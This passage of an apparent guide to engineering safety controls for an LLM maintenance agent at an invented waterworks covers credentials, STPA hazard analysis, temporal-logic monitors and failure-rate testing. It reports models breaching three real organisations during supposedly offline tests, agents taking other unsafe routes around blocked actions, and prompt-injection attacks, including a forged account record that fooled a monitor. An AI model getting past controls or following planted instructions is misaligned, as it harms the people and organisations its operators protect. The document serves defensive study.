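The table has no effect until software enforces it. Security staff already do this for people by giving each employee an account with only the access the job needs and having software check every request. The same methods apply to an agent, with some changes.

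If the invented agent signs in with the maintenance team's shared account, the log will show that "maintenance" requested an isolation, but not whether a fitter or the agent did it. The agent therefore needs its own identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents ten principles from NIST. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for an identity distinct from the people the agent works for and traceable to whoever launched it.

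Least privilege means giving an account only the access it needs. For an agent, NIST also wants that access to be temporary and revocable. The works could issue a new credential for each task. The credential for the pump 2 task would allow isolation requests only for pump 2 and expire when the task ends. If a supplier's document contained hidden instructions to isolate every pump, the permit system would refuse the agent's requests for the other pumps.

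The decision to allow a tool call also has to happen outside the model. An instruction such as "never isolate a pump that isn't in the work order" makes a wrong request less likely, but the model can still misinterpret the instruction. Doshi and colleagues propose that separate software intercept every tool call and check it before it runs. NIST's principles likewise separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", but acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet satisfy all ten principles.

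There is still no official set of security controls for agents. NIST is writing overlays for its SP 800-53 control catalogue, each of which selects controls from the catalogue, adapts them to one kind of system, and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems only as proposed use cases. The only draft on the page was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify.

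In that outline, NIST (2026) put the agent overlay last of five planned publications and combined single-agent and multi-agent systems in one document. It intended to release the first two publications for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), but neither appears on the October page. The main recent change is to the project's name, because a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

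Until NIST publishes its agent overlay, a plant that needs controls for an agent has to adapt the catalogue's itself. It could take the least-privilege control, AC-6, specify that the agent's credential expires when each task ends, and record the reason. Once the overlay is out, the plant can compare its version with NIST's.

### An isolated test that was not isolated

A limit can fail because everyone assumes somebody else is enforcing it. In 2026, Anthropic tested its models on machines with a live internet connection, although the models had been told they were offline. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Parnes is an executive at a security vendor and was writing an opinion piece, but Anthropic had already disclosed the consequences itself. Anadolu Agency reported in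 July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that the models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

The operating limit, "no internet access", was written in the instructions and people assumed it held, but nothing on the network enforced it. A reviewer who read only the test plan would have approved the limit.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since published voluntary advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the technical measures, which include least privilege, single-use test machines, and a strict list of permitted network addresses behind a monitored gateway. The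 agencies advise organisations to design controls expecting that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". After an incident, the organisation should verify that containment works before it lets the agent resume.

It is better to test the access limits before the first run as well, because they can fail without anyone noticing, like the flow switch on the dosing interlock. With the model switched off, an engineer at the invented works could sign in on the agent's machine with the agent's credential and try to open an outside website, cancel an order and isolate a pump that isn't in the work order. All three attempts should fail. The engineer should repeat the test after every change to the network or the permit system.

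### Hazards at a single decision

An agent can cause harm even within its operating limits. To find out how, Hawkins and colleagues break each operating scenario into steps. At some steps the system needs a fact about its surroundings, which the analyst writes as a yes-or-no question, and at others it makes a choice. For each choice, the analyst lists the real state of the world, the state the system has inferred (its "belief state"), the available options and the outcome of each.

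In their example, a robot with an object in its path can continue, slow down, go around or stop. If it continues, it collides with the object, whether or not it has detected it. Even stopping may create an obstruction.

The same method works for the invented agent's decision to close the permit on pump 2, from before the works removed that tool:

| Is the guard really on? | What the agent has inferred | Decision | Outcome |
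|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | Close the permit | Safe |
| Yes | Off | Ask the fitter | Short delay |
| No | On | Close the permit | Pump can start without its guard |
| No | Off | Close the permit | Pump can start without its guard |
| No | Off | Ask the fitter | Safe |

The third row is the accident in which the model took "bearing in, guard to follow" to mean that the job was finished. The fourth row is easy to overlook because the agent can interpret the note correctly and still close the permit, perhaps because its instructions emphasise finishing tasks.

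Hawkins and colleagues therefore leave the belief state out of the final description, because a wrong belief is only one possible cause. They describe a hazardous scenario by its operating scenario, the state of the environment and the decision. In this case, the agent is completing the repair of pump 2, the guard is off, and the agent closes the permit. This wording suits LLM agents because people can decide whether an action was dangerous without first establishing what the model inferred. It also makes the remedy clearer. Better reading comprehension would address only the third row, but having the fitter close the permit addresses both.

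York's guidance, including its argument patterns for organising evidence into an assurance case, covers one autonomous system at a time and only the work done before that system enters service. An analyst who treats each task as a separate system could complete this table for every decision and still miss a hazard that arises between two tasks.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the whole system. Researchers at MIT developed it on the view that accidents often come from unsafe interactions between parts, including parts that work as designed. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach to LLM agents because it doesn't rely on each agent behaving well.

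The analyst identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. Next, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard in some circumstances, and works out loss scenarios that explain why a controller might issue them.

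Doshi and colleagues apply a shortened version to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has tools to list events, change them and send email. They first identify the people affected as the user and the other attendees. They then ask what each group values and define a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Other attendees value timely notice, so another is a late update.

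The next step is to find behaviour that would cause each loss. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, the user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, and the email reveals what the appointment is for, even though every tool worked correctly. The researchers derive two requirements from this: notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and every change must prompt a notification. The second requirement makes the first harder to meet, because each notification is another chance to leak private information. The researchers then convert both into rules that software can enforce. So far they have checked those rules in a formal model, not in a working agent.

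Their version goes directly from losses to behaviour, without a separate step for drawing the control structure. That is reasonable for one agent with three tools, but at the waterworks the next hazard appears in the control structure.

### Two permitted isolations

Suppose the invented works has two service pumps, either of which can supply the town alone. The agent is running two tasks, one to repair a worn bearing on pump 2 and the other to replace a leaking seal on pump 1. At 9:00, in the first task, the agent sees that pump 1 is running. At 9:02, in the second, it sees that pump 2 is running. In each task it then asks for the pump under repair to be isolated. The permit system confirms that both pumps exist and that both reason fields contain text. Two operators each take one request from the queue and carry it out, and the flow stops. The interlock shuts off the chemical feed, but the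 town has no water.

Each task stayed within the envelope. Each had permission for the pump in its work order, made one isolation request, and acted when two pumps were available. Least privilege didn't help either, because each credential gave exactly the access its task needed.

In STPA, the loss is that customers have no water, and the hazard is that no service pump is available. The control structure runs from each task to the permit system, then to the operators and the pumps, in that order. Sensor readings go back to both tasks, but neither task receives information about the other's request.

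STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The STAMP Workshop (2026), a meeting on the method at MIT, supplied sentence templates for them that name the controller, the action, the circumstances and the hazard. For the agent's request to isolate pump 2, they give:

| How the action is unsafe | Example at the invented works | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't request it | A fitter opens pump 2 while it can still run | Pump can start during work |
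| The agent requests it in the wrong circumstances | Another task is already isolating pump 1 | No service pump available |
| The request comes too early, too late or out of order | Pump 1 is due back in service but isn't running yet | No service pump available |
| The isolation ends too soon or lasts too long | The isolation ends before the guard is back on | Pump can start during work |

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to a system whose language models call other software. Its six-item checklist includes incorrect actions as an added item, which is useful for LLM agents because an agent could make a request at the right time but name the wrong pump.

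The second row describes the stoppage, and the analyst now asks how it could happen. The sensor record showed pump 1 running because staff had not yet isolated it. Neither task's record included the other task. The permit system checked requests one at a time, and nothing required an operator to look at a colleague's request. Nothing broke, but as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, the state of the system can make an action unsafe even when every part of a control loop operates properly.

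This could plausibly happen by chance. If isolations last six hours and start at random times of day (both invented assumptions), two on the same day overlap 44% of the time. If they involve different pumps, any overlap stops the flow.

The safety constraint is that at least one service pump must remain available. An instruction to the agent can't guarantee this, because neither task has the necessary information. The permit system does, because it receives every request. It can mark a pump as unavailable as soon as it accepts a request, instead of waiting for staff to act, and refuse any request that would leave no pump available. It must also treat pumps that have failed or that a fitter has isolated by hand as unavailable. Stating such a rule exactly, including what happens when two requests arrive together, requires a more formal notation.

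The works can impose this rule by itself because it controls both tasks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "singular governance". If the pump manufacturer also ran an agent that could stop pumps remotely, the two companies would have to agree on a shared rule, and neither could enforce it alone.

The stoppage could also be missing from the works' incident log. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's controls. Both tasks followed their work orders and broke no rule, so the stoppage would not count as an incident under this definition. The works should also log every period without an available service pump and every isolation request that the permit system refuses.

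A full analysis takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, or four unsafe actions per control action and four scenarios per unsafe action. At that rate, the agent's two remaining tools that can change anything, the ones for isolations and orders, would produce 8 unsafe actions and 32 scenarios, which a small team could review in a few days. The paper proposes using language models to help with larger analyses.

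### Whether the hazards can be listed in advance

The position paper holds that the possible failures of an LLM agent are open-ended and that nobody can list them all at design time. If so, a hazard list for an agent could look complete and still offer little protection.

The claim is right for sequences of actions. A single task has about 30 billion possible sequences, and the hypothetical agent's 200 daily tasks also form 19,900 pairs. The two tasks in any pair might interact.

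The states of the plant, however, can all be checked. Two pumps, each available or unavailable, have four combinations, and only one leaves the town without a working pump. Ten pumps would have 1,024, which software can check almost instantly. The permit system needs only the plant's present state, not its history, to block the step that would stop the flow. The dosing interlock works the same way.

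The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The paper uses its claim to argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance, and its own operational design domain is a set of world states that someone has to define in advance. Even if a plant's operators can never list every way the agent could go wrong, they can still list the conditions the plant must avoid.

Listing states works best when the plant is closed and has instruments. Hawkins and colleagues concede that nobody can specify all the scenarios in detail for an open environment such as a city street. The problem is similar for an agent with a web browser.

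Some hazards are easy to state but hard to detect. The calendar agent's hazard is "a colleague learns something private", but software can prevent this only if it can identify which event titles are private. Doshi and colleagues found that existing methods rely on expensive human labeling or unreliable guesses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) contains a harder case, a safety constraint that requires safeguards to match or exceed the deployed model's "actual capabilities" at all times. No instrument measures those capabilities the way a flow switch measures flow.

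A hazard list can also miss hazards in the assurance tools. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to LLM-based software that helps engineers do hazard analysis. It identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls, governing instructions that change between runs, and a tampered system description that steers the results. A team that uses a language model to draft loss scenarios should add these hazards to its list.

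These limits affect which tools an agent should have. If a team can list and measure the dangerous states, it can build a protective layer that works whatever the agent does. Otherwise, Doshi and colleagues recommend agents limited to a specific task, and accept that some high-stakes settings may call for very little autonomy or no agent at all. The maintenance agent can have its isolation tool once the permit system enforces the two-pump rule. Giving it a web browser would need a much stronger justification, because nobody could write an equivalent rule for everything the agent might find or do online.

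## Writing requirements for sequences of actions

An operator at the invented waterworks would understand "at least one service pump must remain available", but a programmer building the permit system has to decide which records show that a pump is out of service, when it counts as available again, and what to do if two requests arrive together. Many of an agent's duties need to be spelled out in the same way, because they concern sequences of actions and were written for people, who fill such gaps from experience.

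To turn a duty into a rule, an engineer names the events the duty concerns, finds where software records each one, and states which combinations are violations. A monitor, a program that compares a trajectory with the rule, can then check the log afterwards, but it can prevent harm only by checking each action before it runs.

### Five forms of requirement

Most duties about an agent's actions take one of five forms. The examples and figures in this table are invented.

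| Form | Example for the maintenance agent | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never order a part costing more than €500 | The current call |
| Precondition | Request a pump isolation only if a supervisor has approved it | The current call and earlier approvals |
| Order or time limit | The approval must be less than 60 minutes old | The time of each event as well |
| Duty to act | Request isolation within 10 minutes of a fitter reporting a missing guard | The report, a clock and a record of all requests |
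| Risk budget | Hold a task for review once its estimated chance of breaking a rule passes 2% | A risk estimate for the whole trajectory |

The permissions described earlier can usually enforce a prohibition, because a prohibition depends only on the call the agent is about to make, while the other forms of requirement depend on what has already happened.

A single prose clause can mix several forms of requirement. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from military medical evacuation. Aircraft that carry the protective medical marking may transport nothing outside their medical function (a prohibition). Staff may share a casualty's record only if they have authority for that casualty (a precondition). Urgent casualties must be evacuated within the hour (a duty to act with a deadline).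 The researchers split such clauses by the evidence each part needs (location, timing or the meaning of a text) and use a separate monitor for each kind.

### A temporal-logic rule, symbol by symbol

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what is true at different moments. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use a version with variables and time limits. In it, "every destructive action must have been approved earlier" becomes:

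□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

- □ means "at every point in the trajectory".
- ∀a means "for every a", where a is a label that links an action to its approval, such as a file name.
- destructive(a) is true at the moment the agent deletes or cancels a.
- → means "if ... then". When the agent does nothing destructive, the rule holds automatically.
- ◆ means "now or at some earlier point".
- approved(a) is true at the moment of approval.

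An agent that reads a file, obtains approval and then deletes the file satisfies the rule. If the agent deletes the file without approval, the monitor reports a violation at the deletion, and later approval does not change that.

For the invented works, the approval has to name the same pump and be less than 60 minutes old:

□ ∀p (isolate(p) → ◆[0,60) approved(p))

Here isolate(p) is true when the agent asks to isolate pump p. Because p appears on both sides, an approval for pump 1 does not cover pump 2. The interval [0,60) runs from 0 to 60 minutes ago, and the round bracket excludes 60 itself, so an approval given at 9:00 covers a request at 9:59 but not one at 10:00.

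The rule would still allow the 9:00 approval to cover a second isolation at 9:50 if staff returned pump 2 to service at 9:30. If each approval is meant to cover only one isolation, the works can number the approvals and add a condition that no earlier request has used the same number.

### Extending the rule across tasks

In the two-pump stoppage found by the earlier hazard analysis, both tasks could have had fresh approvals for the right pumps. To prevent it, the monitor needs one record covering all tasks, and the rule needs a way to express a condition that lasts. Temporal logic provides the operator S, "since":

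out(p) = (¬returned(p)) S removed(p)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The event removed(p) occurs when the permit system accepts an isolation request for pump p, when a fitter isolates the pump by hand, or when it fails. The event returned(p) occurs when staff confirm that the pump is back in service. A pump is therefore out if something removed it and nobody has returned it since. The rule for the permit system is then:

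□ ∀p (accept(p) → ∃q (q ≠ p ∧ ¬out(q)))

The symbol ∃q means "there is a q", ∧ means "and", and p and q stand for service pumps. In words, the system may accept the isolation of one service pump only if another is not out. If it accepts the request for pump 2 at 9:03, it must refuse the request for pump 1 at 9:04, because the only other pump is already out.

If both requests arrive at the same time, accepting both would break the rule, since each acceptance immediately takes a pump out of service. The formula does not specify which one to refuse. The permit system can settle this by finishing the check and update for one request before starting the next. Otherwise, two copies of the program could each find both pumps available and each accept a request.

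The formula also treats a pump as available until an event removes it, so on the monitor's first day someone must enter the pumps that are already out of service. The rule can't prevent every stoppage. If pump 1 fails while pump 2 is isolated, the town loses its water even though no request broke the rule.

### Testing such rules on recorded attacks

In an October 2026 study, Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through an existing monitor, MonPoly, without modifying it. Some runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails and other data that an agent reads. The rest came from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of individually harmless calls leads up to a harmful one.

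The researchers wrote five rules requiring earlier approval for destructive actions, disabling a protection, payments, sending data out and changing device settings. A script classified each tool call by keywords in the tool's name, counting "delete" as destructive and "approve" as an approval. The study shows which recorded runs the rules would flag, but not how an agent would react to a refusal, because no agent ran during it.

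| Recorded runs | Runs flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs with no attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but across the 22 models whose runs AgentDojo supplies, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks.

We can learn little about temporal logic from these figures, because the recordings contain almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo includes one, so the precondition could never be met and the monitor flagged every action of a risky kind. The researchers acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, so a bank could use such a monitor to choose runs for review but not to block payments.

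A rule that used the history of the run worked better. In two of the banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the ordinary run it pays a supplier whose account appears in the transaction records, while in the attacked run it pays an account that appears only in an email. No check on the payment alone can distinguish these runs. Compared with flagging every payment, allowing payments only to accounts in earlier records reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of ordinary runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary banking runs with GPT-4o, but across 700 such runs from all the models, the history-based rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

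The researchers then attacked their own rule by inserting one line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker's account. The monitor treated the account as known in 94% of the 403 attacked runs that it had previously flagged. When they changed the rule to trust only answers to lookups that the agent had made, this attack never succeeded, and detection stayed the same. It could still succeed if the attacker controlled the system that answers the lookup. For the same reason, the permit system at the invented works should read approvals from the system where supervisors give them, never from text in a work order.

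### Scoring a path against a budget

Some duties limit a risk that builds up over a task instead of forbidding a particular combination of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Each step may be allowed, but together they may leak data. Ordinary access control can't distinguish such a leak from harmless use, because it grants both permissions regardless of what the agent has already read.

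They represent each policy as a function that the software evaluates before every action:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is its path so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the estimated probability that the action would violate the policy. The data-leak policy returns 0 for any action that doesn't send data outside. Otherwise, it returns the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, divided by the maximum on the sensitivity scale.

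Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has read data rated 4 out of 10 and is about to send an email. The leak policy returns 0.4, and a second policy, whose score rises with the length of the path, returns 0.1. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.1) = 0.46. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the two policies fail independently. The software then allows the action, pauses it or ends the task, depending on the organisation's thresholds.

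The budget, B, limits the expected sum of final scores for all tasks across the fleet of agents. If B is 0.1 and a hypothetical 20 tasks are running, their expected final scores can average at most 0.005.

This definition is flawed because it counts only the score at a task's last step. An agent could send the risky email and finish by reading a sensor record, and the leak policy would return 0 for that last step. To limit the risk of each task, an engineer could instead combine the scores of all its steps. If every call had an independent 0.2% chance of breaking a rule, a task of 15 calls would have about a 3% chance of breaking at least one, and it would exceed the hypothetical 2% limit at the eleventh call.

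Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and their company's software uses the scores as severity ratings. Nobody has yet shown that actions scored 0.4 are violations 40% of the time. The software also updates the shared record after a short delay, so two nearly simultaneous requests could both get through, which would be unacceptable for the two-pump rule.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities from recorded runs. In its household robot example, it reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one situation follows another. The monitor uses these counts to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In household tests, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour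 by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but fewer tasks were completed than with prompting. The estimates become less accurate the more the agent's current behaviour differs from the recorded runs.

Blocking individual actions can also fail to make a task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study of customer-service tasks, but it is a good reason to count the tasks agents complete safely and correctly, as well as the actions blocked.

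### Duties to act

The missing-guard duty in the table has this form:

□ ∀p (guard_off(p) → ◇[0,10] isolate(p))

The symbol ◇ means "now or at some later point", so it sets no deadline. A monitor checking a requirement with no deadline could never report a violation while the agent was still running, because the agent might yet act. If the requirement sets a ten-minute deadline, and a fitter reports the missing guard at 9:00 and the agent does nothing, the monitor can report a violation only after 9:10. When the agent fails to act, there is no call for the software to intercept, so a timer outside the model has to raise the alarm.

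This duty conflicts with the approval rule if no supervisor responds within ten minutes, because the agent must then either miss the deadline or request an isolation that nobody has approved. The works has to decide which rule takes priority, or replace the duty with one the agent can always carry out. For instance, it could give the agent a tool for alerting the control room.

In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how often coding agents omit required actions. They ran agents on SusVibes, a benchmark with separate tests for whether code works and whether it is secure, and analysed only the runs whose code worked. When that code failed the security tests, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the trajectory and labelled the failure as a forbidden action, an omitted required action or both.

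With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of runs omitted a required action and 30.00% included a forbidden one. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. The paper does not give the number of runs, but 130 is the smallest number that fits the GLM-5.3 percentages. At least 6% of the GLM-5.3 runs must have had both faults, because only 80.77% failed the security tests.

The two labels are sometimes hard to tell apart. In one example, an agent added a "remember me" option to a login page but no check to reject expired sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol could describe that as omitting a check or as writing insecure login code. The study reports no human review of these labels. Its evidence that omissions are common in this kind of work is stronger than its evidence for the exact ratio.

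The same researchers built ObligationBench from 240 other coding trajectories, half of which had omissions. A model drafted the lists of missing actions, and two experienced software engineers reviewed them independently. The engineers agreed on the complete list for 82.2% of the trajectories before they discussed their differences.

That disagreement reflects the main difficulty in specifying duties to act. A single action can break a prohibition, but someone needs a complete list of what the situation required to find omissions. The list can also grow as the agent works. For example, an agent that decrypts a backup into a temporary file then has a duty to delete that file, even though that wasn't part of its original task.

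Models also perform poorly at this task, with the best of 14 existing models identifying 48.97% of the missing actions. The average across five of the models fell from 43% when at most four actions followed the one that created the duty to 25% when more than sixteen did.

One remedy is to attach the duty to an event the agent must reach, such as the end of the task. This makes the duty a precondition, so the agent may not finish until it has deleted the file. Feng and colleagues tested a looser version, in which a model trained for this purpose listed any missing actions when a coding agent first tried to finish. The number of tasks with working and secure code rose from 12 to 28 out of 186. An agent that crashes never reaches the end of its task, so urgent duties still need a timer.

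### Where translation fails

A rule can follow the syntax of its notation and still misstate the duty. Dantas and colleagues report that when language models translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the results on one benchmark had the right meaning. These figures can't be applied directly to temporal logic, which differs from planning languages, but a syntax checker would miss this kind of error in either.

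People also make such mistakes. In the evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues translate the duty to evacuate urgent casualties within the hour into a condition that the aircraft may launch only if the casualty event occurred within the past hour. Read literally, their formula forbids a launch 61 minutes after the event, even though the casualty still needs help, and it allows the aircraft never to launch. They acknowledge that their framework cannot express duties about the future.

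In the replay study, Kekatos and colleagues describe one rule as requiring consent "less than 24 h old", but its formula uses the interval [0, 24], which also accepts consent exactly 24 hours old. Their keyword for approvals, "ack", matched unrelated tool names in AgentDojo's Slack tasks until they corrected it. In one STAC attack, the agent's own call to a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" satisfied the approval requirement, although the name does not show whether a person confirmed anything.

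A good way to catch these errors is to write short trajectories, decide from the prose requirement which ones should pass, and run them all through the monitor. For the approval rule at the invented works, the trajectories could include approvals that are 59, 60 and 61 minutes old, an approval for the wrong pump, and one that arrives after the request. The maintenance manager can judge these cases without reading the formula.

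In other cases the formula is correct, but the monitor cannot observe a fact the formula depends on. A supervisor at the works might approve an isolation by radio, and the monitor would refuse a request that complies with the duty. If an agent writes a script and runs it as a single step, the monitor may record the call that starts the script but none of the actions inside it.

Adding a field to the log won't help if the event it would record never happens. AgentDojo's users send one message at the start, so they can't approve anything later. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose users take part throughout, Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 trajectories. The works would similarly have to change its procedure so that supervisors record approvals in the permit system.

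Some duties contain a word that requires judgement, such as "appropriate". According to Kaptein and colleagues' summary, the EU AI Act requires "appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness". At the works, a duty might be to request isolations "at an appropriate time". An engineer could replace that phrase with "not between 6:00 and 9:00", when demand is high. Staff can test this rule and predict its results, but it would allow an isolation at 22:00 while firefighters were drawing water from the mains.

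It is better to turn the measurable part of the duty into a rule and leave the rest as a question. Kekatos and colleagues do this for an aircraft that carries ammunition while marked as medical. Whether this is perfidy, a war crime, depends on intent, which no monitor can establish. Their software therefore refuses the flight based only on the observable facts. Their monitor also distinguishes definite violations from presumed ones, which rest on an uncertain reading of a text. An organisation can refuse both kinds automatically or send the presumed ones to an operator.

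### A second model or a person

A second language model can read every trajectory and answer questions that no formula covers. A person can't read them all at the invented works, where the agent makes 3,000 calls a day. Formal rules also miss many unsafe trajectories when the danger lies in what a text means. Most of the unsafe cases in R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent records, are of this kind. The rules from the replay study flagged only 23.6% of its unsafe records, and also flagged 16.3% of its safe ones.

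Models judge some questions more reliably than others. Feng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same missing action, and human reviewers agreed with 95% of its answers in a sample of 400. Finding the missing actions was much harder. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the existing models at this task, named fewer than half of them. It recognised that something was missing in 93% of the trajectories with omissions, but it also wrongly reported omissions in 21% of those without any.

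Suppose that 10 of the agent's 200 daily tasks omit something (an invented figure) and that these rates carry over from coding. The model would flag about 9 of the 10, along with about 40 of the other 190. A supervisor would then review 49 tasks instead of 200, and would have to work out what was missing from the roughly one in five with a real omission.

Letting the judge model make the final decision has drawbacks. Kaptein and colleagues require policies to give the same result for the same input, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision, but a language model may give different results. The judge may also make the same errors as the agent, and a planted instruction that misleads the agent may mislead the judge if both read the same text.

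A person has the authority to decide what "appropriate" means in a new situation and can use information that isn't in any log. But people tire, and as Kaptein and colleagues point out, a reviewer with pages of context to read and little time may approve everything. Leaving every uncertain case to a person therefore works only if there are few such cases.

The most defensible arrangement lets the judge model hold an action but never permit one that a fixed rule forbids or that needs a person's approval. Its false alarms cause delays, but when it misses a problem, the works is at least as well protected as it was without the model. To apply "an appropriate time", the permit system could refuse isolations during the fixed hours, and the judge model could hold a request if the operators' notes mention a fire or a burst main. A supervisor would then decide whether the isolation could wait.

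## Setting failure rates and testing against them

A rule such as "request an isolation only with a fresh approval" defines a violation but doesn't set how many violations the works can accept. That limit can't be zero for anything that depends on the model's judgement, because no amount of testing can show that an agent will never misread a note. An assessor needs a tolerable rate, a unit for measuring it, and a test big enough to show that the agent meets it.

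### Integrity levels and the choice of unit

Each of IEC 61508's four safety integrity levels (SILs) covers a tenfold range of failure rates. The standard has one scale for functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
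| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The pressure valve in IEC's example may fail at most once in 150 demands, so it belongs in SIL 2.

Meeting these ranges is only part of what a level requires. Relays wear out at random, and engineers can estimate how often from failure records. A wrong specification causes systematic failures instead. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, repeats the standard definition of a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that people can remove only by changing the design, the procedures or something similar. Engineers can't dependably estimate the rate of such failures from records, so IEC 61508 prescribes development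 methods that get stricter at higher levels.

When an agent misreads a note, the failure is systematic, although it looks random. If the agent misreads one note in 1,000, replacing the server won't lower that rate, because the new server will run the same model.

The unit matters because an agent acts so often. Suppose the invented maintenance agent gets one call in 1,000 wrong. At 125 calls an hour, it makes an error about every eight hours. SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or one in 12.5 million calls at this pace. The two rates differ by a factor of 12,500, but they aren't directly comparable because few of the agent's errors would be dangerous. A needless query about vibration, for example, harms nobody.

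A failure rate per call is the easiest to measure and the easiest to make look better than it is. If the agent starts reading every sensor record twice, it makes more calls and this rate falls, while the number of wrong isolations stays the same. A rate per task is closer to what the maintenance manager cares about. A rate per hour or year suits a hazard, because people decide how much risk to tolerate over time, not per software call. For a dangerous action, the works should therefore start from a tolerable number of events per year and divide it by the number of times a year the agent could cause one.

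### From one call to a whole task

If each call fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* calls contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the invented agent, *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 15, so 1.49% of tasks would contain an error. At 200 tasks a day, that is about three tasks.

Real errors are rarely independent. Once the agent mistakes a half-finished repair for a finished one, its next several calls will probably be wrong too. If a failed task contains five wrong calls on average, the same overall rate of 1 in 1,000 calls makes only 0.3% of tasks fail, or about three every five days. Fewer tasks fail, but each failure is worse because later steps that might have revealed the mistake repeat it.

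Dependence between calls can also make the failure rate higher than the formula predicts. Suppose a team tests single calls, each from a fresh start, and measures an error rate of 0.1%. In real tasks, the record grows with every call, and the error rate might rise steadily from 0.1% on the first call to 0.5% on the fifteenth (these figures are also invented). About 4.4% of tasks would then contain an error, or nine a day instead of three. Teams can account for this by testing whole tasks and counting the ones that fail.

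Whole tasks can also fail together. If fitters adopt an abbreviation that the agent misreads, every task with that abbreviation may fail in the same week. An average of three failures a day would then be too high for the quiet weeks and too low for the bad one.

### How large a test has to be

Suppose the works wants evidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. It runs *n* tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, a clean result would have probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the works needs enough tasks to push this below 5%:

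(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

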